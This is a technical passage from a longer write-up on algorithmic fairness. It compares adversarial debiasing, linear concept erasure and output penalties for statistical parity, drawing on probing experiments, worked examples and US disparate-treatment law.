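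The result is exact only for a, the input to the logistic function σ. FairGNN applies its covariance penalty to the score f = σ(a). Because σ is nonlinear, two groups with the same average a but different spreads can have different average scores. Suppose a is normally distributed with mean 1 in both groups, with standard deviation 1 in one group and 2 in the other. The average scores are then about 0.70 and 0.65, so the penalty can still reduce a difference of about 0.05.

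### Training that has not reached the optimum

The covariance penalty is more useful before training reaches that optimum. Let d be the difference between the groups' average values of a, measured in standard deviations, and suppose the groups differ only in this direction. For small d, the best linear adversary improves on a constant prediction by about p(1 − p)d²/2. The adversarial loss therefore pushes the encoder to reduce d with a strength equal to the slope of this improvement, p(1 − p)d, which shrinks as d does. With a scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the absolute covariance between S and a is p(1 − p)d, so its slope stays at p(1 − p) however small d becomes.

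Suppose the task loss falls at a rate g as d grows, because the groups have different base rates. An adversarial term with weight γ then stops reducing the gap at

d = g / (γ·p(1 − p)),

whereas an absolute covariance penalty pushes d all the way to zero once λ exceeds g/(p(1 − p)). With equal groups, g = 0.05 and γ = 1, the adversarial term leaves d = 0.2. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, that is a parity gap of 8 points at a threshold midway between the two averages. A covariance penalty with λ above 0.2 would remove it. The squared mean gap would not, because its slope also fades as the gap closes.

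This calculation assumes an adversary that is always fully trained. A real adversary lags behind the encoder, which further weakens the adversary's signal. Both effects may help explain why FairGNN's parity gap grew when Dai and Wang removed the covariance penalty and kept the adversary.

### Equal averages and unequal spread

A linear adversary and a covariance penalty can both be at their optimum while decisions differ widely. Suppose a has mean 0 in both groups, with variance 1 in one group and 4 in the other. The average of a is the same in both, so the best linear adversary ignores Z. Both distributions are symmetric around 0, so the average score is one half in both, and the covariance penalty is zero. The acceptance rates depend on the threshold:

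| Cut-off on a | Same cut-off on the score | Accepted, variance 1 | Accepted, variance 4 | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13.6 |

A selective employer would favour the group with the wider spread, and a lenient employer would favour the group with the narrower spread. Someone who checked only the usual threshold of 0.5 would find perfect parity.

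An adversary that can use a² would detect the difference in spread. With groups of equal size, the log-odds of belonging to the wider group are 0.375a² − 0.693, so the best rule is to guess "wider group" whenever |a| > 1.36. This rule has a balanced accuracy of 66.1%, and an adversary with one hidden layer can approximate it.

A stronger output penalty would work too. Correlation alignment compares the variances of the scores, which are about 0.04 and 0.10 here. Squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) on a is 0.087 with a kernel width of 1, but only 0.002 with a width of 10, which is too small to have much effect on training. A smoothed threshold would detect the 15-point gap if it were centred on a cut-off of 1, but not if it were centred on 0. In this example, at least one of the two terms has to be sensitive to a difference in spread, because two terms that compare only averages would miss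 it.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Researchers have studied the linear case closely because it has an exact solution that needs no adversarial game. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, call a representation linearly guarded if no linear predictor of S beats the best constant guess under any convex loss. They prove that this happens exactly when every group has the same average Z. Equal averages are sufficient because, under a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss is at least what it would be if each person's Z were replaced by their group's average. If those averages are equal, this replacement gives everyone the same input, so the predictor can't beat the best constant guess.

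LEACE edits a finished representation Z. It rescales Z so that every direction has equal variance, removes the direction that correlates with S, and reverses the rescaling. Among all linear edits that equalise the groups' averages of Z, this one changes Z the least.

The paper lists "every linear classifier exhibits statistical parity" among the conditions equivalent to linear guardedness. This holds for the average value of a linear output but not for decisions at a threshold, as the example with unequal spread shows.

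Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies encoded by BERT, a language model, with gender as S and profession as the task. After the edit, logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance. Accuracy on professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and a summary of the gaps in true-positive rates between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they fitted a new linear head to the edited representation, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the improvement. Training a new head can therefore bring back much of a disparity even when no linear probe can detect gender in Z. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers neither true-positive rates nor a choice among many professions.

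Cross-entropy can hide leakage. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an extreme case, in which a classifier always gives the correct group a probability just above one half. This classifier is 100% accurate but barely beats random guessing in cross-entropy. The example with unequal spread has a milder version of the problem, since no linear adversary can improve on chance in cross-entropy, but guessing "wider group" whenever *a* exceeds 1 gives a balanced accuracy of 57.5%.

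A limit on the accuracy of linear adversaries also limits the parity gap of linear heads. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, with two groups of equal size, if no linear adversary beats 50% accuracy by more than ε, the decisions of any linear yes-or-no head are nearly independent of the group. Their limit of 4ε applies to the sum of the differences for "yes" and "no", so the parity gap is at most 2ε. If ε is 5 percentage points, the gap is at most 10 points. This is the total variation bound restricted to linear heads, and it gives weaker protection because it doesn't cover deeper heads.

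The guarantee also fails for heads with more than two outcomes. If one group occupies the top-right and bottom-left quarters of a square and the other group occupies the remaining two, a single straight line can't separate them, but a four-way classifier that predicts the quarter reveals everyone's group. In tests on biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues built classifiers with four to eight outputs that recovered gender almost perfectly after linear erasure. Ordinary classifiers that distinguished between two professions leaked much less.

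*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further limits. LEACE equalises the groups' average representations only for the people used to fit it. A linear probe fitted to those same people must perform at chance, so its result is no evidence that group information has been removed for anyone else.

The other limit concerns equalised odds. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average Z of people with positive and negative labels, and suppose these averages don't depend on the group. The difference between the groups' overall averages is then

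(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀),

where π₁ and π₀ are the groups' base rates. If the base rates differ, equalising the overall averages as well forces m₁ = m₀, and no linear head can get any signal about the label from the averages. An encoder that keeps that signal must therefore leave linear group information among people with the same label. He and colleagues found such information after LEACE in all four image encoders they tested on CelebA. An output penalty for equalised odds is therefore not redundant after this kind of debiasing.

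### Fresh probes and the training adversary

The theory assumes that training ends with the best possible adversary of its kind. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on Twitter messages. A head used the encoder's output to predict either a message's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The encoder was also trained, through gradient reversal, against an adversary with one hidden layer that tried to predict the writer's race, gender or age. The race labels came from a model of dialect, so they are only a proxy. Every label was evenly split, so chance accuracy was 50%.

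After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary. They trained and tested the probe on the same messages. The last column of the table gives the parity gap of a head that repeated the probe's guesses, derived from the link between balanced accuracy and parity.

| Task and attribute | New probe, ordinary encoder (%) | Adversary's final distance from 50% (points) | New probe, adversarial encoder (%) | Parity gap of that probe as a head (points) |
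|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 1.0 | 56.0 | 12.0 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 3.9 | 63.1 | 26.2 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 0.5 | 58.5 | 17.0 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 0.4 | 57.3 | 14.6 |

For sentiment and race, the adversary finished at 49.0%, while the new probe reached 56.0%. On 166,000 messages not used in training, a probe reached 59.7%. Probes also beat the adversary on a held-out tenth of the training data, so the encoder hadn't merely memorised how to hide race in its own training messages.

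Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary with up to 8,000 hidden units, larger weights and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the race probe's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the main task. No setting removed all the leakage. On a version of the data where race and sentiment were correlated, as group and label usually are in fairness problems, the probe's accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary, 60.6% with one and 58.6% with five.

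These results show that the adversary's own accuracy can't prove that an output penalty is unnecessary. They don't show that a penalty would have helped, because they don't include the parity gaps of the sentiment and mention heads. In the balanced data, race didn't help predict the label, so using it would have done little to improve those heads' accuracy.

An adversary can fail to predict S where an identical probe succeeds, and an experiment in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) suggests one reason. A classifier trained on the raw output of an adversarially trained encoder could not predict S at all, but the same classifier succeeded after the researchers standardised each coordinate of Z to a common scale. Standardising adds no information, so Z already contained the group information in a form that was slow to learn by gradient descent.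 A head could learn to use it in the same way, especially if it includes a normalisation layer.

### Fair decisions from a leaky representation

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, with eight methods on six datasets. They varied the weight on fairness from 0 to 1, then predicted S from each representation using AutoML, software that automatically searches many types of model and their settings. This took about 110,000 AutoML fits.

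Encoders that add randomness or round Z to a few values brought AutoML close to chance at high fairness weights. With deterministic encoders, including one trained by gradient reversal, AutoML stayed well above chance at many or all weights. But all eight methods made about equally fair decisions. On COMPAS, the gradient-reversal method made mostly fair decisions from a representation that still contained information about S.

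Cerrato and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the leakage. If every layer of a deterministic network maps different inputs to different outputs, then Z contains exactly as much information about S as the original attributes. But a layer whose weights ignore one input doesn't meet this condition, so a deterministic network can remove information, and LEACE does so with a single linear map. The theorem also doesn't cover how hard the remaining information is to extract. It is better read as a warning that nothing in ordinary training particularly favours weights that delete group information completely.

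They attribute the fair decisions to a weak head. When S and the label are correlated, a weak head captures less of the difference between the groups' labels, so its decisions are more equal. If that is why the parity gap is small, a better head on the same Z could widen it again, and an output penalty would then not be redundant.

Later probing studies find less leakage with some methods, but the type of probe still matters. Shkabrii and colleagues used a non-linear probe to recover S from the part of Z that their classifier reads. With linear probes on frozen features from CLIP, a large image model, they found balanced accuracies of only 50–64% for that part. Tang and colleagues found that deepening their attacker from three hidden layers to ten raised its accuracy by only about one point.

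Even non-linear probes recover little group information from some encoders. Boosted decision trees, which can detect far more than a linear probe, came close to chance on the tabular model of Kenfack and colleagues. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports that probe scores fell from 0.93 to about 0.57 on Adult, with similar results for linear and non-linear probes. Leakage after debiasing is common, but its size varies so much between methods that each encoder needs its own test.

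### From leakage to disparity

Group information that leaks into the representation creates unequal decisions only if the classifier head uses it. Two papers from 2026 give lower bounds on the disparity that this leakage causes, but both bounds concern average outputs rather than decisions.

Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, start from the correlation r between S and one direction of Z. If σ is the standard deviation of Z in that direction, the groups' averages differ by exactly

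|r|·σ / √(p(1 − p)).

A correlation of 0.1 means the group means differ by 0.2 standard deviations when the groups are equal in size, and by 0.46 when one group makes up 5% of the population. A head that uses this direction reproduces the difference, so the worst head of a given sensitivity has at least this much disparity. This lower bound is zero when the correlation is zero, so it does not capture disparity that arises when the groups differ only in spread.

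If the groups' average scores along this direction differ, their rates must differ at some threshold, but not necessarily at the one in use. Bingham and colleagues therefore go too far when they also conclude that any way of dividing people by thresholds along this direction gives the groups different rates. In the earlier example with two people in each group, the average scores differ, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts one person from each.

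Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, ask how much disparity a typical head has rather than the worst one. They study speech encoders, where one set of directions in Z carries the meaning of a sentence and another carries the speaker's voice. Let Λ measure the overlap between the two sets, from 0 when they are at right angles to 1 when they coincide. For a linear head that reads only the directions for meaning,

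average squared disparity = δ²Λ/m,

where δ is the distance between two groups of speakers and m is the number of directions in each set. With m = 8, δ = 1 and Λ = 0.1, a typical disparity is about 0.11. Across ten encoders, the measured disparity tracked Λ closely, with a correlation of 0.93.

The formula relies on strong assumptions, including that meaning and voice simply add together in Z and that the groups differ in a random direction. Still, it shows why leakage doesn't always lead to disparity. If Λ is zero, a probe may identify the speaker's group perfectly while the head treats all groups alike. Shamsaie and Modarressi's repair keeps the voice information but separates it from the meaning, which reduced the overlap by 72% and roughly halved the disparities. An output penalty could work similarly, since it pushes Z only in the directions the head uses.

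Leakage is a poor guide to disparity in image experiments too. In *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026), the method with the best parity results constrains only the output, so its encoder need not remove group information, and another method's features hid demographic groups better from a linear probe. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares classifiers trained on biased data with one trained on balanced data. The classifier trained on balanced data had much higher worst-group accuracy, but its features leaked about as much group information.

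### A guarantee for one population

Even a perfectly invariant representation is invariant only for a particular population. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no useful representation can guarantee parity for every population. If a classifier accepts some people and rejects others, then someone in one group must get a different decision from someone in the other. In a population split evenly between people like these two, the parity gap is 100 percentage points, because everyone in one group is accepted and everyone in the other is rejected.

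That population is extreme, but milder shifts are routine. Lechner and colleagues describe a representation built on 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, then used at a bank branch that receives 80 applications from the first group and 37 from the second. The changed ratio does not itself affect parity, which compares each group's acceptance rate, but a change in the kind of person who applies can. Suppose Z records a single yes-or-no trait that half of each group had in the original data. If 70% of one group's applicants at the branch have the trait and 40% of the other's do, a head that accepts people with the trait has a 30-point gap in acceptance rates, even though the encoder has not changed.

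If each group's distribution of Z shifts by at most τ in total variation distance, the parity gap of any head grows by at most 2τ, so an owner who expects small shifts can still offer a useful guarantee. Lechner and colleagues accept that parity is achievable when the population is known and fixed. Similarly, Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) note in *Deep Concept Removal* that adversarial methods achieve independence only for the distribution of their training data.

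For equalised odds, Lechner and colleagues prove an impossibility result that holds even when the population stays the same. If two different tasks involve the same people and base rates differ between groups in at least one task, no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and also force every head to satisfy equalised odds on both. Parity avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the label.

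An output penalty is no more robust to a shift, since it too equalises the groups only on its training data, but the organisation using the head can reapply it after one. The branch needs to know its applicants' groups, but not who repaid, to estimate the new gap and retrain the head with a penalty. A vendor who receives a frozen Z may have no other way to restore parity during training.

### When the penalty adds something

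The most informative way to decide whether to add a penalty after debiasing Z is to train the intended head without one and compare the groups' acceptance rates on held-out people. If the gap is acceptable, the penalty has little to add for that head, no matter how much group information a probe can extract from Z. The held-out set must be large enough to measure the gap precisely. With 1,000 people in each group and acceptance rates near 30%, the margin of error is about 4 points, so a measured gap of 1 point doesn't establish that the true gap is below 2.

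The penalty is also unnecessary when the owner can keep the total variation distance tolerably small on the population the head will serve. A covariance penalty on a linear head's output before the logistic function adds nothing once a linear adversary has reached its optimum. A fresh probe on new people is a better check of whether the adversary has reached that optimum than the adversary's own score.

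A penalty has more to offer in these cases:

- The adversary is poorly trained or its weight is too small to overcome the task loss, and the head still uses what remains. Even a simple covariance penalty can help here.
- The adversary detects only differences in averages, and the penalty compares whole distributions or decisions at the threshold in use.
- Someone replaces a weak head with a stronger one, or applies the encoder to a population with different applicants.
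- The goal is equalised odds and the debiasing targeted parity. The penalty then pursues a different criterion, though one that conflicts with parity when base rates differ.

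## Does an output penalty put group information back into the representation?

An adversary trains the encoder to remove group information from the representation Z, but an output penalty can reward the encoder for keeping it. The most accurate way to equalise decisions is usually to apply a different standard to each group, and a network that doesn't receive S can do this only by estimating S from X. If the encoder stores that estimate in Z, the output penalty conflicts with the adversarial term in a joint objective.

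### Why the most accurate fair classifier uses group thresholds

Let η be the probability that a person's true label is positive, given X and S, and let d be the decision (1 or 0). The accuracy of any decision rule is then

P(Y = 0) + E[d·(2η − 1)].

Suppose a parity limit fixes the share of each group that gets a positive decision. Accuracy is highest when positive decisions go to the people with the highest η in each group, so each group has its own cut-off. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, prove this for exact parity and for limits that allow some gap. They also prove that a classifier without access to S can't be more accurate than one with these cut-offs at the same acceptance rates.

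For example, suppose four loan applicants from group A have a 90%, 70%, 60% and 30% chance of repaying, and four from group B have a 60%, 40%, 30% and 10% chance. A single cut-off of 50% accepts three from A and one from B, and gets 5.7 of the eight decisions right on average. The best rule that accepts both groups at the same rate takes two from each and gets 5.3 right. It rejects the applicant from A who has a 60% chance of repaying and accepts the applicant from B who has a 40% chance.

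Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, show what replaces the group cut-offs when S isn't an input. Let η(x) now be the probability of a positive label given X alone, g(x) the probability that someone with attributes x belongs to group 1, and p the share of people in group 1. The difference between the groups' rates of positive decisions is

E[d·(g(X) − p)] / (p(1 − p)).

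A classifier that maximises accuracy minus λ times this difference therefore gives a positive decision when

η(x) > ½ + λ·(g(x) − p) / (2p(1 − p)).

With groups of equal size and λ = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.60 for someone who clearly belongs to group 1, 0.58 for someone with a 90% chance of belonging to it, 0.50 for someone whose attributes give no information about group, and 0.40 for someone who clearly belongs to group 0. If S is an input, g(x) is always 0 or 1, and the rule reduces to one cut-off per group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends these individual cut-offs to several sensitive attributes.

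The same thing happens when the prediction is a number such as a salary. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that, with two groups, the best fair prediction without S depends on x only through the best unconstrained prediction and an estimate of group membership. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, extend this to penalties that only reduce the disparity. With a penalty based on squared Wasserstein distance, their solution pairs people who probably belong to different groups and moves their predictions together. If the unconstrained predictions are h₁ and h₂, the first becomes

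h₁ + λ|d₁|(h₂ − h₁) / (1 + λ(|d₁| + |d₂|)),

where |d| measures how strongly a person's attributes reveal their group, from 0 to 2 for equal groups. Take λ = 1, h₁ = 10, h₂ = 6 and |d₂| = 1. Someone who clearly belongs to the first group (|d₁| = 2) drops from 10 to 8. Someone with a 55% chance of belonging to it (|d₁| = 0.2) drops only to 9.6.

The correction depends on which group a person appears to belong to, so it can be unfair within a group. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants whose past employers had looked only at work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. A classifier trained for near-parity without sex as an input used hair length as a proxy for sex. It rejected some short-haired women whom an unconstrained classifier would have hired, and hired some long-haired men whom the unconstrained one would have rejected.

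These theorems describe the best decisions, but they don't require Z to reveal S. The head needs only one number per person, η(x) minus the correction, and an encoder could compute it before the last layer. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks store group membership in Z.

### Probing penalised networks

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, tested this on CelebA photographs. They chose nine of the 40 yes-or-no attributes, which gave 72 pairs of label and sensitive attribute. For each pair they trained ResNet50, a standard image network, with the squared mean gap as the penalty, at twelve strengths from 0 to 30. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe to predict the sensitive attribute from the last layer. They excluded networks whose decisions had become nearly constant under the penalty.

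Probe accuracy rose with the strength of the penalty in 71 of the 72 pairs, and the correlation was statistically significant in 62. The one negative correlation was not significant (p = 0.64). With attractiveness as the label and sex as S, probe accuracy rose by more than 8 points to 98%, making the probe about as accurate as the network that Lohaus and colleagues trained explicitly to predict sex.

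They found similar results with a smaller network, MobileNetV3-Small, and on FairFace, another photo dataset. A penalty on the absolute difference in averages also tended to raise probe accuracy, though the trend was less often significant. "Massaging", which changes some training labels to make the two groups' base rates more similar, tended to raise it too. Massaging adds no penalty to the loss, so the cause is probably the goal of parity rather than the form of the penalty.

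### Rebuilding a fair network from two heads

To test whether the head uses the group information in Z, Lohaus and colleagues trained a separate network with two linear heads on the same last layer. One head, f, predicted the label, and the other, g, predicted S. They combined the two as

F(x) = f(x) + a₁·g(x) + a₂.

A weighted sum of two linear heads is also a linear head, so the combined network has the same architecture as a penalised one. But the combined network uses group membership explicitly, because the term a₁·g(x) raises or lowers a person's score according to their apparent group.

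Lohaus and colleagues then chose a₁ and a₂ to copy the decisions of a penalised network. For attractiveness and sex, the copy agreed with the penalised network about as often as a second penalised network trained from a different random start did. They also subtracted a multiple of g(x) from the penalised network's score, which recovered the decisions of an unconstrained network about as well as retraining would. The match was worse for some other tasks, such as predicting whether a face looked young.

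They also asked how many decisions would change if a person's apparent sex changed. In the two-headed copy, they replaced each person's g(x) with the median value for the other sex. For the fairest networks that predicted attractiveness, about 30% of decisions changed, compared with about 7% when they only retrained a network. With massaging, the figure reached 35%. For smiling, where the penalty reduced the parity gap only from 15 to 10 points, too few decisions changed to distinguish the effect from that of retraining.

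These percentages are roughly what group thresholds would produce. If the copy applies a higher cut-off to group A than to group B, the swap changes the decision for everyone whose score f is between the two. The share of each group affected equals the gap that f would have at the other group's cut-off, minus the gap that remains. So the swap would change about 30% of decisions for a network that reduces the gap from 40 points to 10, and about 5% for one that reduces it from 15 to 10. The 30% measures how many people the correction affects, but the evidence that a penalised network works this way comes from the copy's accuracy.

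### The penalty against explicit thresholds

Using eight labels, and sex as S, Lohaus and colleagues compared the penalty with methods that openly set a separate threshold for each group. The table shows the number of labels for which ResNet50 achieved each reduction in the parity gap.

| Method | Gap at least halved | Gap cut by at least 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds, with S known | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
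| Two heads, with S inferred | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Massaging | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Penalty on squared mean gap | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

For the five labels where the penalty halved the gap, accuracy with the penalty ranged from 2.7 points below that of the two-headed network to 1.2 points above it. The main difficulty with the penalty was getting the gap small. For attractiveness, the gap stopped falling at about 10 points.

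Some of this weakness comes from the penalty used, whose gradient shrinks as the gap closes, and from the training procedure. Lohaus and colleagues kept the model from the epoch with the best average precision on validation data, which does not account for fairness. With the absolute penalty, MobileNetV3-Small reached both targets for all eight labels, but its accuracy on smiling fell to about 50%, which is chance level.

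### Limits of the evidence

A penalty can make the encoder keep information about S that it would otherwise discard, or store it in a form that is easier to read, but it can't create information that X lacks. A rise in a linear probe's accuracy doesn't show which happened, because a non-linear probe might have identified sex just as well before the penalty. The rise still matters for a joint objective, since many adversaries are linear or small.

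Photographs also make sex unusually easy to infer. On tabular data where S is hard to predict from X, estimating S would help less, and the effect on Z might be weaker. The experiments used only penalties on average scores, so they don't show what penalties on whole distributions do. Two networks can make the same decisions for different reasons, so a successful copy doesn't prove that the penalised network computes a separate estimate of S, though the probe results make that explanation more likely. Lohaus and colleagues conclude only that some methods treat groups differently on some datasets.

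They didn't test methods that remove group information from Z, and they expected their results not to apply to them.

### Opposing gradients in a joint objective

An adversary that makes Z invariant to group prevents this at the last layer, because the head then can't apply a correction by group. Invariance implies parity, so the two constraints are compatible when both hold exactly. They can still conflict during training, and in the compromise it reaches when the weights on the constraints are finite.

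For example, suppose Z has two coordinates. The first, z₁, measures qualifications and averages δ higher in group 1. The second, z₂, is useful only for identifying the group and averages k higher in group 1. The head computes z₁ − z₂, so the groups' average outputs differ by δ − k. Suppose also that the groups are equal in size and that the spread within each group is 1 for z₁ and 0.5 for z₂.

The squared penalty is (δ − k)². For small differences, the best linear adversary's gain over guessing is about (δ² + 4k²)/8, where the factor of 4 reflects the smaller spread of z₂. The gradients are:

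| Term | With respect to δ | With respect to k | At δ = 0.4, k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output penalty | 2(δ − k) | −2(δ − k) | (0.4, −0.4) |
| Adversarial term | δ/4 | k | (0.1, 0.2) |

Training moves against the gradient, so both terms reduce δ, the difference in measured qualifications. The adversarial term also reduces k, but the penalty increases it because more group information in z₂ cancels more of the gap.

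*Balancing Fairness and Performance in Healthcare AI* (Wang and Yang, 2025) defines two gradients as conflicting when their dot product is negative. Here the dot product is 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.04, so the gradients conflict. In this example, they conflict whenever k is between δ/4 and δ. When k is below δ/4, the positive δ term in the dot product outweighs the negative k term, so the gradients of a joint objective need not conflict throughout training.

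The weights determine the compromise. Suppose the task loss holds δ fixed, because qualifications help to predict the label. With penalty weight λ and adversarial weight γ, k settles at

k = 2λδ / (2λ + γ).

If both weights are 1, k is two thirds of δ. The difference in average outputs falls from δ to δ/3, but the distance between the groups in Z is 67% larger than with the adversary alone. If γ rises to 10, k falls to δ/6, and most of the difference in outputs returns unless training also reduces δ, which lowers accuracy. In real training, the head's weights would also change, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

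Wang and Yang's method removes conflicts by projection. If the gradient v conflicts with the gradient u, the method replaces v with

v − (v·u / |u|²)·u,

which no longer has a component against u. Applied in both directions to the example, it changes the combined gradient from (0.5, −0.2) to (0.63, −0.09). Training would then reduce δ faster and add group information more slowly, but it would still add some.

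Wang and Yang tested projection on a different conflict, between the task loss and penalties for violating equalised odds by race and sex. On records of 10,673 addiction patients, their measure of unequal error rates by race fell from 0.051 to 0.037, while AUC fell only from 0.864 to 0.861. They used logistic regression, which has no shared encoder, so the results don't show whether projection would help when an adversary and an output penalty are combined.

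When Dai and Wang varied FairGNN's two weights, increasing the adversarial weight eventually widened the parity gap, which is some indirect evidence of conflict. But they reported neither gradients nor probes of Z, which could have distinguished conflict from the general difficulty of adversarial training.

### Group information in earlier layers

Even an invariant Z may depend on group information in earlier layers. Suppose a test score u averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, with the same spread in both, and that X also reveals the group. An encoder can work in two steps:

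1. The first layer computes h₁ = u and h₂ = S.
2. The last layer computes Z = h₁ − h₂.

Z then has the same distribution in both groups, so an adversary given Z predicts group no better than chance. But a probe on the first layer identifies everyone's group perfectly, and changing h₂ while keeping u fixed changes Z by 1. Without h₂, any Z that rises with u would differ between the groups, so the encoder would have to discard much of the information in the test score to make Z invariant. In this example, the encoder can keep useful information and still produce an invariant Z because it uses S early.

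If X reveals the group imperfectly, the correction produces the same unfairness within groups as the hair-length example. Suppose the estimate of S is right for 90% of each group. To equalise the groups' average Z, the last layer must subtract 1.25 times the estimate. It subtracts nothing for members of group 1 whom the first layer misclassifies as group 0, so their Z is 1.25 higher than that of other members of group 1 with the same test score. A linear adversary wouldn't detect this, because the groups' averages are equal.

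Lohaus and colleagues raised this possibility and left it for future work. Since then, no published study appears to have trained a network with both an adversary and an output penalty and then probed it layer by layer. The closest evidence comes from models trained without an output penalty.

In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to summarise hospital notes and used gradient reversal to remove patients' recorded race from the final-layer vector at the last position of the prompt. New probes on that vector predicted race with close to 20% accuracy, which is chance for five equally common groups. But race remained much easier to recover from the average of the same layer's vectors across the whole prompt. An adversary can therefore succeed on the vector it is trained on while group information remains elsewhere in the same layer.

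Networks can also restore group information after its removal. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) erased linear information about gender from the input of each layer in two speech models. The early layers recovered it almost completely, probably from non-linear traces the erasure missed, but the last two layers couldn't. This suggests that removal is more durable near the output, where fairness methods usually place the adversary. It also means that finding no gender information in the last layer is poor evidence that earlier layers lack it.

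Some methods constrain earlier layers. DRAlign, which Shkabrii and colleagues compare with their method, aligns the reasons for decisions across groups in intermediate layers. Another option would be to put an adversary on every layer, but in the example above that would prevent the encoder from calculating the correction.

### Less consistent explanations

If an output penalty makes a network treat people according to their apparent group, explanations of its decisions might also become less consistent across groups. Popoola and Sheppard tested a related idea in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (March 2026), but with a penalty for equalised odds rather than statistical parity.

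Their measure uses integrated gradients, a method that divides the difference between a person's score and a reference score into a contribution from each attribute. They explained each person's score twice, once relative to the average member of each group with the same true label. The explanation disparity is the distance between the two explanations after scaling. A second penalty in their training objective directly reduces this disparity. The table shows their results on COMPAS.

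| Training loss | AUC | Equalised-odds gap | Explanation disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.981 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Task and equalised-odds penalty | 0.800 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| Task and explanation penalty | 0.980 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| All three | 0.979 | 0.017 | 0.023 |

The outcome penalty alone increased explanation disparity by 0.004 (14%), which is consistent with the threshold argument but weak evidence for it. The penalty left the equalised-odds gap unchanged at 0.017, so the less consistent explanations can't be a trade-off for fairer outcomes. The ablation has no error bars, and the increase is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.018 for the unconstrained network in the main COMPAS experiment. The unconstrained network's disparity in that experiment was also 0.193, more than six times its disparity in the ablation.

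Results for other outcome-based methods were mixed. A method that sets group thresholds for equalised odds reduced explanation disparity from 0.169 to 0.116 on a bank marketing dataset but increased it from 0.190 to 0.210 on German Credit. Across 140 trained models, the equalised-odds gap explained only about 6% of the variation in explanation disparity. Equal outcomes and consistent explanations therefore seem to be largely separate goals. The effect of a parity penalty on explanations was not tested here.

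### Disparate treatment in law

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, where people are treated differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, where an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a group. A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, bans different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even as affirmative action. Lohaus and colleagues argue that their two-headed network breaks this rule by design, and that penalised networks that behave the same way probably do too. They say it is no defence that the network infers the characteristic instead of receiving it as an input. Some legal scholars regard fairness constraints in the initial design as the safest option for decision-makers, while others think that using racial data in training already shows an intent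 to treat races differently. A defendant could also argue that the training labels were biased, so people with similar scores weren't really in similar situations. An adversary on Z wouldn't necessarily resolve the legal question, because decisions could still depend on group membership inferred in an earlier layer.

EU law gives more room to correct indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact. The analysis by Lohaus and colleagues dates from 2022, so it isn't a reliable guide to how US courts or agencies would treat such a network in late 2026. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. That weakens one legal reason for seeking parity, but an executive order can't repeal the statutory ban on different cut-off scores.

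## What statistical parity costs in accuracy by each route

When two groups have different base rates, a classifier that makes no errors accepts them at different rates. A classifier that satisfies parity must therefore make some errors, whether training constrains the representation Z, the predictions or both. The minimum error is the same for every method, but in practice constraining Z usually lowers accuracy more than constraining the predictions does.

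### The minimum error under parity

As the discussion of the MEPS data noted, a group's rate of positive decisions can differ from its base rate by at most its error rate, because each wrong decision adds or removes one positive. Under parity both groups have the same rate of positive decisions, r, so

|π₁ − π₀| ≤ |π₁ − r| + |r − π₀| ≤ error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 0.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this bound, and McNamara, Ong and Williamson published a similar result the same year. Any remaining parity gap lowers the minimum by the size of the gap. The bound holds for every classifier, however much data or computing power went into training it.

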